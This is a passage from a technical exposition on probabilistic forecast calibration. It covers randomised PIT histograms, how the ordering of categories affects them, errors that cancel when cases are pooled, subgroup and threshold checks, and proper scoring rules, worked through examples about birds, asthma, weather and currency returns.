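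A nominal outcome has a cdf only after the analyst numbers its categories. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) notes that these numbers show only whether two outcomes are the same, so a nominal outcome has a mode (its most common category) but no median.

### Any order fixed in advance is valid

Suppose a forecast gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that the next bird at a garden feeder will be a robin, a sparrow or a wren, respectively. Whatever order the species are listed in, each gets an interval as wide as its probability, and the three intervals cover 0 to 1 without overlapping. The randomised PIT is therefore uniform if the forecast is right, as it was for the asthma categories.

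This argument works for each prediction separately, so the order of the categories can change from one prediction to the next, as long as it depends only on what was known before the outcome.

The intervals do have to cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. In *Diagnostics for categorical response models based on quantile residuals and distance measures*, Araripe, de Lara and colleagues (2023) apply Dunn and Smyth's residuals to nominal data without choosing an order. They write each outcome as a row of zeros with a single 1 and use the joint cdf of the row. For one observation in a category with probability π, their formula gives a random value between 1 − π and 1. A robin would get a value between 0.5 and 1, a sparrow between 0.7 and 1, and a wren between 0.8 and 1. These intervals overlap, and no value falls below 0.5 even if the forecast is perfect. Araripe and colleagues standardise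 the residuals and compare them with residuals from data simulated from the fitted model. That comparison doesn't require uniformity, and it worked well in their simulations. But an analyst who compared the values directly with a uniform distribution would wrongly reject correct models.

### Renumbering and reversing ordinal categories

For ordinal outcomes the natural order is the obvious choice, and the numbers assigned to the categories don't affect the PIT. Mild, moderate and severe could be 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100. If g is any increasing function, then Y ≤ y exactly when g(Y) ≤ g(y), so the cdf of the renumbered outcome has the same value at g(y) as the original cdf has at y. The same is true just below each category, so the intervals and the PIT values don't change. Resin and colleagues show that the double PIT is unaffected too.

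Listing the categories from severe to mild also leaves the verdict unchanged. An interval from a to b becomes the interval from 1 − b to 1 − a, and the randomised PIT becomes

1 − F(Y) + V(F(Y) − F(Y−)) = 1 − [F(Y−) + (1 − V)(F(Y) − F(Y−))].

The expression in square brackets is the original transform with 1 − V in place of V. Since 1 − V is also uniform, the new values have the same distribution as one minus the old ones. The new histogram mirrors the original, so it is flat exactly when the original is flat. A rising slope becomes a falling one, which still means attacks are more severe than predicted, because severe attacks now get low values.

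The double PIT does not have this symmetry, because it uses only the upper end of each interval. In the earlier example with the forecasts (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼) and (¼, ¼, ½), it missed two badly wrong forecasts. With the categories reversed, F(Y) equals ¼ in a third of cases, but the forecasts imply a sixth, so the double PIT detects the error. An analyst who uses it on ordinal data should therefore apply it with the categories in both orders.

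With two categories, the only alternative order is the reverse, so the order never matters for yes-or-no outcomes. With k categories there are k! orders, which form k!/2 pairs of mirror images. That leaves 3 different orders to check for three categories, 12 for four and 1,814,400 for ten.

### What an arbitrary order does to the histogram

Suppose the true probabilities for the birds are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of the forecast 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are the numbers of the asthma example, and the density over each interval is again the true probability divided by the forecast one. Reordering the species moves the blocks of the histogram around:

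| Order | Densities from left to right | Mean PIT | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, wren | 0.8, 1, 1.5 | 0.565 | Rising slope |
| Robin, wren, sparrow | 0.8, 1.5, 1 | 0.535 | Hump |
| Sparrow, robin, wren | 1, 0.8, 1.5 | 0.535 | Lopsided U |

For asthma attacks, the slope meant that outcomes were too high, and a hump would have meant that the forecasts were too wide. Neither reading makes sense for bird species, because they have no natural order. The error is that there were fewer robins and more wrens than forecast.

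The error shows up in every order, because with a single fixed forecast some block always differs from 1 unless all the probabilities are right. But the order affects how easily a test detects the error. For an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the forecast, a 5 per cent test of the mean needs about 157 birds in the first order and more than 500 in either of the others. A chi-squared test that compares the observed and predicted numbers of each species needs about 140 in any order, so it is the better test for a single fixed forecast.

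### An order in which the errors cancel

When forecasts vary, the order of the categories can hide errors completely. Resin and colleagues construct an example with three categories and three equally common forecasts. The table gives the PIT density in each quarter of the unit interval, first with the categories in the order 1, 2, 3 and then with categories 2 and 3 swapped.

| Forecast for 1, 2, 3 | True probabilities | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 1, 3, 2 |
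|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 0 | 4/3, 4/3, 0, 4/3 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 5/12, 1/6, 5/12 | 5/3, 1/3, 1/3, 5/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 |
| **All together** | | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 13/9, 5/9, 1 |

With the categories in the order 1, 2, 3, category 1 of the first forecast occupies the first two quarters of the histogram, with density (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3. Category 2 occupies the third quarter, with density (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3, and the last quarter is empty because category 3 never happens. The third forecast leaves the first quarter empty in the same way. The second forecast has too many values in both outer quarters and too few in the middle, which exactly offsets the other two, so the combined histogram is flat even though all three forecasts are wrong.

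If the categories are put in the order 1, 3, 2, the intervals for categories 2 and 3 swap and the errors no longer cancel. With 360 predictions, the four quarters would hold about 90, 130, 50 and 90 values instead of 90 each. If the forecasts were right, each count would have a standard deviation of about 8, so the second and third quarters are each nearly five standard deviations from the expected 90.

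### Testing over all orders

For nominal outcomes, Resin and colleagues therefore define three versions of probabilistic calibration. A forecast is fully calibrated if its randomised PIT is uniform in every order of the categories, and partially calibrated if it is uniform in at least one. It is average calibrated if the cdf of the PIT, averaged over all k! orders, is that of a uniform variable:

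(1/k!) × the sum over all orders of P(U ≤ u) = u, for every u between 0 and 1.

Full calibration implies both partial and average calibration, but neither of those implies the other. The example above is partially calibrated because the order 1, 2, 3 gives a flat histogram. It is also average calibrated, because the order 2, 1, 3 gives densities of 1, 5/9, 13/9 and 1, whose deviations from 1 cancel those of the order 1, 3, 2, and the remaining three orders are mirror images of these. Resin and colleagues also give a four-category forecast that is average calibrated although no order makes its PIT uniform.

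Averaging over all orders makes errors harder to see. The average includes each order and its reverse, so its histogram is always symmetric and cannot show an overall slope. In the bird example, the density of the average histogram stays between 0.9 and 1.1, while a single order gives densities from 0.8 to 1.5. Testing several orders separately keeps more of the evidence of errors.

Fully calibrated forecasts can still give wrong probabilities. In another example from Resin and colleagues, six forecasts for three categories are equally common, and the PIT is uniform in all six orders of the categories. But half of the forecasts give their most likely category a probability of 2/3, and in those cases that category occurs 4/5 of the time.

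Counting equations shows that such examples must exist once forecasts vary enough. Suppose there are three categories and the forecast probabilities are positive multiples of 1/n. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such forecasts. For each one, two of the three true probabilities can vary freely, which gives (n − 1)(n − 2) unknowns. If the forecasts are equally common, a flat histogram requires n − 1 equations in each of the six orders, or 6(n − 1) in total. At n = 9 there are 56 unknowns and 48 equations. The equations hold when the true probabilities equal the forecast ones, and because there are more unknowns than equations, they also hold for other true probabilities close by. In those cases the forecasts are wrong but pass in every order.

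### Checks that need no order

An analyst can also check the stated probabilities directly, which does not require ordering the categories. Resin and colleagues define several such checks for nominal outcomes.

Class-wise calibration means that each category occurs as often as stated. Among all the cases where the forecast gave wrens a probability of 0.2, one in five birds should be a wren, and the same should hold for every species and every stated probability. A reliability diagram for each category checks this by plotting how often the category occurred against its stated probability.

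Confidence calibration makes the same demand of the most likely category only, whichever that is. Among the cases where the top category had a probability of 0.7, it should occur 70 per cent of the time. One reliability diagram is enough, even with a thousand categories. (If several categories tie for the top, the check uses their combined probability.)

Modal calibration asks whether the forecaster's favourite is the right one. Among the cases where the forecaster considered a robin most likely, robins should in fact be the most common outcome. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each outcome followed each favourite, is enough to check this. For 360 predictions in the example where the errors cancelled, the expected counts are:

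| Favourite | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Category 2 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Category 3 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

The second row shows the failure. Category 2 was the favourite there but was the least common outcome, occurring in 20 cases when the forecasts implied 60. The column totals are 130, 100 and 130 instead of 120 each, so the forecasts also lack marginal calibration, which requires the average forecast to match the overall distribution of outcomes. The forecasts still pass the confidence check, because every favourite had a stated probability of one half and the favourites came up in exactly half of the cases (80 + 20 + 80 = 180 of 360).

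The confidence and modal checks detect different errors. A forecaster who is certain of robins when they make up 60 per cent of birds has picked the most likely bird but is far too confident. If the forecast probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the true ones are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the first category has the correct probability but is wrongly forecast as the most likely. Resin and colleagues therefore suggest combining modal, marginal and confidence calibration as a practical routine, though they say nobody has tried it yet. For a more thorough check, they recommend class-wise checks together with PIT checks that put the categories in several different orders, possibly chosen at random.

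### Ordering outcomes by a score

A score function can give nominal outcomes a meaningful order. It assigns a number to each outcome, so the forecast implies a distribution, and therefore a cdf, for the score. Body weight, for instance, would put the birds in the order wren, robin, sparrow. The mean PIT in the example would then be 0.465, and a value below one half would mean that the visitors were lighter than forecast. Outcomes with the same score merge into one category, so the check cannot detect a mistake in how the forecast divides probability between them.

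The score can also come from the forecast itself. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) sorts the categories from most to least probable for each case. The paper is about conformal prediction, which builds sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the second label gets the interval from 0 to 0.6, the first gets 0.6 to 0.9 and the third gets 0.9 to 1. The method then picks a random point in the correct label's interval. If the probabilities are right, this value is uniform for both easy and hard cases. Romano and colleagues point out that most other scores in conformal prediction lack this property.

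*Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) uses the same intervals as the bird example in its proof and calls the result "a discrete probability integral transform". It also notes that uniformity does not generally hold for simpler scores, such as one minus the probability of the correct label, or for versions without the random number.

With this order, high values correspond to outcomes the forecaster considered unlikely. A rising histogram therefore shows that the forecaster was too confident in the most probable categories, whatever the categories are. Work on language models uses a related score, the logarithm of a word's rank among the model's predictions.

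Errors can stay hidden even when the order is meaningful. In the example with three wrong forecasts, sorting the categories by predicted probability also gives a flat histogram. The categories with the highest predicted probability fill the lower half of the interval and occur half the time, as predicted. The errors in the remaining categories cancel, whichever of the two tied categories comes first.

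### Why the order must come before the data

The proof of uniformity fails if the order of the categories depends on the outcomes. For example, an analyst who always puts the observed category last will tend to get values skewed towards 1, even if the forecasts are good.

Choosing a single order for the whole data set after looking at it is less blatant but still misleading. Suppose a forecast correctly gives each of three species a probability of one third. By chance, some species will turn up more often than others, and an analyst who arranges them from least to most common always gets a rising histogram. In large samples, a 5 per cent test of the mean of the mid-PIT then rejects the correct forecast about 12 per cent of the time. With ten equally likely species, it does so about 90 per cent of the time.

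One remedy is to choose the order on half of the data and run the test on the other half. Another is to fix several orders in advance and correct for using them all. If there are M orders, M times the smallest p-value is a valid p-value, and so is twice the average of the p-values. Pournaderi relies on both rules because they hold under any dependence between the tests, and tests on the same data are usually dependent.

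Learning an order from data is reasonable when the aim is to build a model. *Identifying the Most Appropriate Order for Categorical Responses* (Wang and Yang, 2024) treats the order as part of a regression model and chooses it with AIC or BIC, two criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters. Wang and Yang prove that if a true order exists, it has the highest likelihood in large samples, although other orders may tie with it. For example, the widely used cumulative logit model usually fits equally well when the order is reversed.

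Wang and Yang used data on people killed by the police in the United States from 2000 to 2016, with the categories shot, tasered, both, and other. They found that a model with a chosen order predicted these outcomes significantly better than one that treated them as nominal. Checking the ordered model requires new data, because a PIT test on the same cases would reuse an order chosen to fit them.

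### Several variables at once

Rosenblatt's transformation raises the same problem for the order of variables, because it transforms each variable given the ones before it. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) observe in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* that when a forecast covers several different quantities, they have no natural order.

The earlier example from Pournaderi had two standard normal measurements with a correlation of 0.9 and an observed pair of (2, 0). Transforming the first measurement first gave 0.977 and 0.000018. Transforming the second measurement first gives 0.5 for its value of 0. The first measurement then has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the observed 2 is 4.59 standard deviations too high and gives 0.999998. The same unlikely pair therefore produces a value near 0 in one order and near 1 in the other.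 A test that counts only low values as evidence against the model would reject it in the first order and accept it in the second, so the test has to be two-sided.

On the normal scale the two results are (2, −4.13) and (0, 4.59), and the squares in each add up to 21.05. Pournaderi proves that this sum is the same in every order for any multivariate normal model. Reordering only changes how the departure is divided among the transformed values. For other continuous distributions, the order doesn't affect the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one distribution can be told from another.

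This differs from the example with categories, where one order hid the errors completely. Rosenblatt's transformation keeps all the information about an observation, since one can recover the original values from the transformed ones. A pooled histogram mixes values from different forecasts without recording which forecast each came from, which is how the errors could cancel.

A sum of squares that is the same in every order can serve as a test. If the model is right, the sum for two variables is chi-squared with 2 degrees of freedom and exceeds 21.05 with probability 0.000027. For a normal model, this test is equivalent to ordering all possible outcomes by their predicted density and finding the probability of one with a lower density than the outcome observed. The statistician George Box proposed this transform for distributions in general in 1980. It is the continuous counterpart of sorting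 categories by predicted probability.

Another order-free test, the symmetric-root test, converts the variables into independent standard normal ones with a formula that treats every variable alike, then tests for extreme values among the results. Pournaderi compared both tests with a method that draws twelve random orders, applies Rosenblatt's transformation in each and pools the evidence. One way to pool it is to average e-values. Under a correct model, an e-value is a non-negative statistic with a mean of at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5 per cent of the time.

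The comparison used ten normal variables, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. In one case a single variable had the wrong mean. In the other all ten did, with the overall departure kept at the same size. Simulation set the threshold of each test so that it rejected a correct model 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each test detected the error:

| Test | One variable wrong | All ten wrong |
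|---|---|---|
| Average e-value over 12 orders | 72.8% | 66.2% |
| Average p-value over 12 orders | 73.0% | 57.7% |
| Smallest p-value over 12 orders | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Sum of squares | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Symmetric root | 72.3% | 37.6% |

The symmetric-root test does well only when the error is concentrated in one variable, and the sum of squares is mediocre in both cases. The average e-value is close to the best in both, so it suits an analyst who doesn't know what kind of error to expect. These results cover only wrong means, and Pournaderi leaves errors in spread and shape to later work.

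Pooling adds less when compared with a single random order. When one variable had the wrong mean, the average e-value gained about 2 percentage points at a correlation of 0.2 and 6 points at 0.8. Pooling also makes the verdict more stable. In a similar design, two analysts who each drew one random order would disagree on about 12 per cent of observations, but on only about 3 per cent if each drew twelve.

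Pournaderi also applied the method to the daily returns of nine currencies against the US dollar, which have no natural order, only arbitrary ones such as alphabetical order. The model was a multivariate normal distribution, tested on every day from 2016 to 2025 after being fitted to the previous year's returns. At the 5 per cent level, the average e-value rejected the model on 3 per cent of days in 2021 and 6 per cent in 2017, both calm years. It did so on 32 per cent of days in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 55 per cent in 2022, when American interest rates rose sharply. The strongest evidence against the model came on 24 June 2016, after the Brexit referendum, when sterling fell 8 per cent.

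On these data, pooling twelve orders raised the rejection rate by 0.4 percentage points over a single random order, with a standard error of the same size. The order hardly mattered because the model passed on ordinary days whichever order was used, and the worst days were so extreme that it always failed on them.

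## What can a flat histogram hide?

A histogram of pooled PIT values can be flat even when the predictive distributions are wrong, because errors in different cases can cancel out.

*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a quantity equals 20 for every input x, and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For each x, a forecaster issues a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 20 + Φ⁻¹(x). The PIT value is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(x)) = 1 − x, which is exactly uniform. Yet the forecast mean rises from 18.04 at x = 0.025 to 21.96 at x = 0.975, even though the quantity is constant.

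### Three forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues used simulated weather to show that a flat histogram can hide worse forecasts. Each day, the state of the atmosphere is a number μ drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. Three other forecasters do worse, but their histograms look the same as the ideal forecaster's.

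The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 (1 from μ and 1 from the day's noise). Every outcome is a draw from that distribution, so the PIT is exactly uniform. The forecasts are calibrated, but they give no information about how one day differs from another.

The unfocused forecaster knows μ but puts only half the weight on the right distribution. The other half goes to a copy shifted by τ, which is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. To see why the histogram is flat, measure everything from μ and take any u between 0 and 1. On a +1 day, let x be the point where the forecast cdf reaches u, so that

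½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = u.

On a −1 day the forecast distribution has the same shape but is shifted down by one unit, so its CDF reaches u at x − 1. The outcome falls below x with probability Φ(x) and below x − 1 with probability Φ(x − 1), and x was chosen so that these probabilities average to u. The PIT is therefore exactly uniform, although the outcome falls below the forecast median on 69 per cent of the +1 days and 31 per cent of the −1 days.

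The last forecaster is named after the meteorologist T. M. Hamill, who warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms. An ensemble is a set of runs of a weather model from slightly different starting points. A rank histogram counts how often the observation ranks lowest, second lowest and so on among the runs, and analysts read it like a PIT histogram. In the simulation, Hamill's forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One sets the mean 0.5 too high, another sets it 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. The shares of their PIT values below 0.1 are 21.7, 3.7 and 4.8 per cent, which average 10.1.

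Hamill's histogram is not perfectly flat, but the cdf of the PIT values is never more than 0.0032 from the diagonal. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level rejects uniformity only when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which falls to 0.0032 when n is about 180,000. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 days, all four forecasters' histograms looked flat, and each forecaster's 90 per cent intervals contained between 89.5 and 90.7 per cent of outcomes.

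### Probabilistic, marginal and auto-calibration

We can use three definitions to describe what each of these forecasters gets right. Let F be the forecast, which varies from case to case. Let Y be the outcome and U the randomised PIT.

- Probabilistic calibration: P(U ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.
- Marginal calibration: P(Y ≤ y) = the average of F(y) over all forecasts, for every y.
- Auto-calibration: P(Y ≤ y, given F) = F(y) for every y.

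Auto-calibration implies the other two. Among the cases with the same F, the outcomes follow F, so U is uniform within each such group and hence uniform overall. Averaging both sides of the auto-calibration equation over the forecasts gives marginal calibration. There are no other implications among the three, as these examples show:

| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
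| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climatological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfocused | Yes | No | No |
| Sign-reversed | No | Yes | No |
| Three-category example | Yes | Yes | No |

The unfocused forecaster's coin toss adds spread, so the average forecast has variance 2.5, while the outcomes have variance 2. The sign-reversed forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean −μ instead of μ. The average of these forecasts matches the long-run distribution of outcomes, but 46 per cent of outcomes fall outside its 90 per cent prediction intervals.

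The three-category example, which Resin and colleagues work through, shows that probabilistic and marginal calibration together are still not enough. Each forecast occurs a third of the time:

| Forecast for 1, 2, 3 | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

All three forecasts are wrong, but each category occurs a third of the time, which matches the average of the forecast probabilities. The PIT falls in the first quarter of the unit interval with probabilities 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4 under the three forecasts. These average 0.25, as do the probabilities for each of the other quarters.

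The climatological forecaster passes every check in the first table because auto-calibration requires only that outcomes follow the forecast distribution whenever that forecast is issued. It does not require forecasts to use all the available information. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it is the correct distribution given that information. The climatological forecast is ideal when no information is available. They prove that any ideal forecast has both probabilistic and marginal calibration. The unfocused forecast lacks marginal calibration, so it is not ideal relative to any body of information.

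### Why yes-or-no outcomes are different

With only two possible outcomes, errors can't cancel in this way. Suppose the forecasts are for "dry" or "wet", with dry as the lower category. Take the days when the forecaster gives dry a probability p, and let q be the share of them that turn out dry. Their PIT values have density q/p below p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) above it, so the density has a single step at p, of height

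(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

The step vanishes only if q = p. Forecasts that state a different probability have their step elsewhere, so they cannot cancel this one. A flat histogram therefore requires q = p at every stated probability, which for two categories is auto-calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this also holds when p varies continuously. The change in density between two levels is then the sum of the steps between them, and it can be zero for every pair of levels only if almost all the steps are zero.

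With three categories, two different forecasts can have a step in the same place. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, half of the forecasts are (½, ½, 0) and half are (½, ¼, ¼). The lowest category occurs three quarters of the time under the first and one quarter under the second. The first forecast's PIT density is 1.5 below one half and 0.5 above it. The second's is the reverse, so the combined histogram is flat.

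Many other properties, such as class-wise calibration and double PIT calibration, are the same as auto-calibration for yes-or-no outcomes. Marginal, confidence and modal calibration remain weaker, as do some definitions based on quantiles. For example, a forecaster may give dry weather a probability of 0.3 on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half, when the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. Both pairs average 0.45, so the forecasts have marginal calibration. But the PIT is not uniform, because its density is 1.08 below 0.3, 0.85 between 0.3 and 0.6, and 1.05 above 0.6.

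The equivalence concerns exact uniformity, and with limited data the histogram may be a poor way to find the error. A chi-squared test on those three stretches needs about 900 forecasts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. Comparing the frequency of dry days with the stated probability, separately for the two forecasts, needs a little over 200.

### Flat in every order and still wrong

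For nominal outcomes, even testing every order of the categories can fail to expose the errors. These are the six equally common forecasts from Resin and colleagues whose histogram is flat in every order:

| Forecast for 1, 2, 3 | True probabilities | Top category: stated | Top category: true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 14/15, 1/30, 1/30 | 2/3 | 14/15 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
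| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/5, 4/5 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/5, 8/15, 4/15 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 4/15, 1/5, 8/15 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4/15, 8/15, 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

The forecasts also have marginal and even modal calibration. Yet favourites given a probability of 2/3 occur 4/5 of the time, and those given 1/2 occur only 1/5 of the time.

A single reliability diagram for the top category shows both errors. Suppose there are 600 forecasts, half giving the top category a probability of 2/3 and half giving it 1/2. In the first half, the top category should occur about 200 times but occurs about 240 times, which is nearly five standard deviations too many. In the second half, it should occur about 150 times but occurs about 60 times, more than ten standard deviations too few.

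### Checking within subgroups

Because the errors cancel when an analyst pools the cases, the analyst can look for them by drawing a separate histogram for each group of cases. The analyst must define the groups using only what was known before the outcome. Otherwise, even perfect forecasts can produce histograms that aren't flat. For example, if the asthma model is right, the PIT values of the severe attacks alone all lie above 0.8.

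Splitting the days by the sign of μ reveals the problem with the climatological forecaster. Its mean PIT is 2/3 when μ is positive and 1/3 when μ is negative, so a few dozen days are enough to detect the difference. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* describes this kind of check for weather ensembles, such as evaluating each weather regime separately.

The faults of the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster can be detected from the forecasts and outcomes alone. When the unfocused forecast has a mean above zero, it is more likely to have been shifted upward than downward, so outcomes tend to be lower than forecast. The mean PIT is 0.45 on those days and 0.55 on the others, a difference that takes about 260 forecasts to detect. Splitting the forecasts by their stated standard deviation can reveal the fault in Hamill's forecaster. The 90 per cent intervals contain 97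 per cent of outcomes when the stated standard deviation is 1.3 and 86 per cent when it is 1.

Checking subgroups separately can also reveal bias against a group of people. Suppose the asthma model gives every patient probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for women and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the model is auto-calibrated over all patients, but it understates the danger to women and overstates it for men. The histogram for women slopes upwards, with a mean of 0.565, and the one for men slopes downwards, with a mean of 0.435. No check that uses only forecasts and outcomes can find this error, because the forecast is the same for both sexes, so the analyst must also record each patient's sex. Research on fairness extends this idea to calibration within many groups at once, called multicalibration.

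However, each group must be large enough to test, which in this example means about 157 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. An analyst who tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm if the model is right for all of them. Testing each group at the 0.25 per cent level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, but each group then needs about 300 patients.

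### Dependence over time and space

An analyst can also test whether neighbouring PIT values are correlated, as Diebold and colleagues did. This only requires keeping the forecasts in their original order.

The test finds nothing wrong in the simulation because μ is independent from day to day. Wallis and James Mitchell object in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example is unrealistic in some respects. Real weather persists from day to day. If the correlation between one day's μ and the next were 0.8, successive outcomes would have a correlation of 0.4, and the climatological forecaster's successive PIT values would have a correlation of about 0.38. A test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this dependence after about 53 days. The ideal forecaster's PIT values would still be independent.

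Testing for independence answers the objection to the PIT only for the climatological forecaster. The unfocused forecaster tosses a new coin each day, and Hamill's forecaster picks a new student each day, so their PIT values stay independent however persistent the weather is. Independence tests detect forecasters who ignore past information, but can miss random errors.

Hamill warns that a significance test needs observations far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. If ten neighbouring weather stations always record almost the same error, 1,000 PIT values from them carry little more information than 100.

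The paper also shows that each variable's histogram can be flat even when the forecast gets the relation between the variables wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the right distribution for the temperature in each of two towns, with variance 1, but treats the towns as independent when their correlation is 0.8. Both histograms are flat. The forecast variance of the sum is 2 but the true variance is 3.6, so the histogram for the sum is U-shaped. The forecast variance of the difference is also 2 but the true variance is 0.4, so the histogram for the difference is hump-shaped. A forecast of several quantities therefore needs checks on combinations of them as well as on each one.

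### Reliability diagrams for ordered outcomes

An analyst can also turn a forecast of a number into yes-or-no forecasts by choosing a threshold t and asking whether the outcome is at most t. Threshold calibration requires

P(Y ≤ t, given F(t)) = F(t)

for every t. Each threshold has its own reliability diagram. Averaging the equation over the forecasts gives marginal calibration, so the unfocused forecaster must fail at some threshold. At t = 0, for example, when this forecaster states a 9 per cent chance of an outcome below zero, such outcomes occur 13 per cent of the time.

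These diagrams show which stated probabilities are wrong and by how much, but they need plenty of data. If events given a 9 per cent probability actually happen 13 per cent of the time, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 390 forecasts close to 9 per cent at that one threshold.

Even a full set of diagrams can miss errors. The six wrong forecasts that only the double PIT exposed pass at every threshold, in any order of the categories. For example, two of them give the lowest category a probability of 0.4. That category occurs with probability 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other, so the diagram for the lowest threshold shows the average, 0.4, which matches the forecast. Testing auto-calibration directly requires grouping cases by the whole forecast distribution, which is rarely practical with more than two categories because few cases share exactly the same forecast.

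### Sharpness and scoring rules

None of these checks rewards a forecaster for being informative. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should aim for the sharpest predictive distributions they can issue while remaining calibrated. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, for example by the width of their prediction intervals. In the simulation, it separates the four forecasters that the histogram could not:

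| Forecaster | Average width of 90% interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

How safe the aim is depends on the kind of calibration. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, its variance equals the variance of the outcomes in the cases where that forecast is issued. On average, extra information cannot increase that variance, so no auto-calibrated forecaster can have a smaller average variance than the ideal forecaster.

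A forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram even when its forecast variances are wrong every day. Suppose the outcomes have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on half of all days and 0.25 on the other half. Following a construction by Gneiting and colleagues, a forecaster can issue distributions with variance 0.625 on the volatile days and 0.156 on the calm ones, and the PIT will be exactly uniform. The average forecast variance is 0.39, compared with a true average of 0.53. Anyone choosing the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram would therefore pick this one over the ideal forecaster, even though it badly understates the risk on volatile days.

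Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they measure calibration and sharpness together. The logarithmic score is the penalty −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density and y the outcome. If the true density is g, forecasting f instead of g raises the expected penalty by the average of ln(g(y)/f(y)) over outcomes y drawn from g. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is positive unless f and g are the same distribution, so a wrong forecast has a higher expected penalty than the true distribution, however sharp the forecast is.

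The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. It adds up the squared errors of the yes-or-no forecasts at every threshold. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. It is also less sensitive to extreme outcomes. If the forecast is standard normal and the outcome is 6, the logarithmic penalty is 18.9, about thirteen times the ideal forecaster's average, while the CRPS is 5.4, about ten times that average.

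Scores need only the forecasts and outcomes, with no subgroups or bins, and can distinguish forecasters using few forecasts. With the logarithmic score, about 33 forecasts give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the ideal forecaster is better than the climatological one, and about 113 give the same chance for the unfocused one. But these figures depend on having the ideal forecaster for comparison. An average score of 1.53 is neither good nor bad by itself, because it depends on how predictable the outcomes are. A score also does not identify the error. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster have almost the same score, and the subgroup histograms are needed to show that the unfocused forecaster misplaces the centre of the distribution and Hamill's also gets the spread wrong.

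## What changes when the predictive distribution is fitted or simulated?

The theorem for continuous variables requires F to be the true distribution of the outcome, chosen without using that outcome. But analysts usually estimate F from data, often the same data they then test, or have only random draws from it.

Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to two observations by setting its mean to their average. The observations then lie equally far on either side of the fitted mean, so their PIT values add up to exactly 1. The mean PIT is therefore one half for every data set and provides no evidence about whether the model is right.

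### Fitted parameters

With n observations the effect is weaker, but it still arises because each observation pulls the average towards itself. If the true standard deviation is 1, the difference between an observation and the average has variance 1 − 1/n instead of 1. The PIT values therefore bunch in the middle, as they do when forecasts are too wide. In a simulation of 100,000 PIT values, *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023) replaced the true mean of a normal distribution with a sample average, and the hump in the middle was larger for smaller samples.

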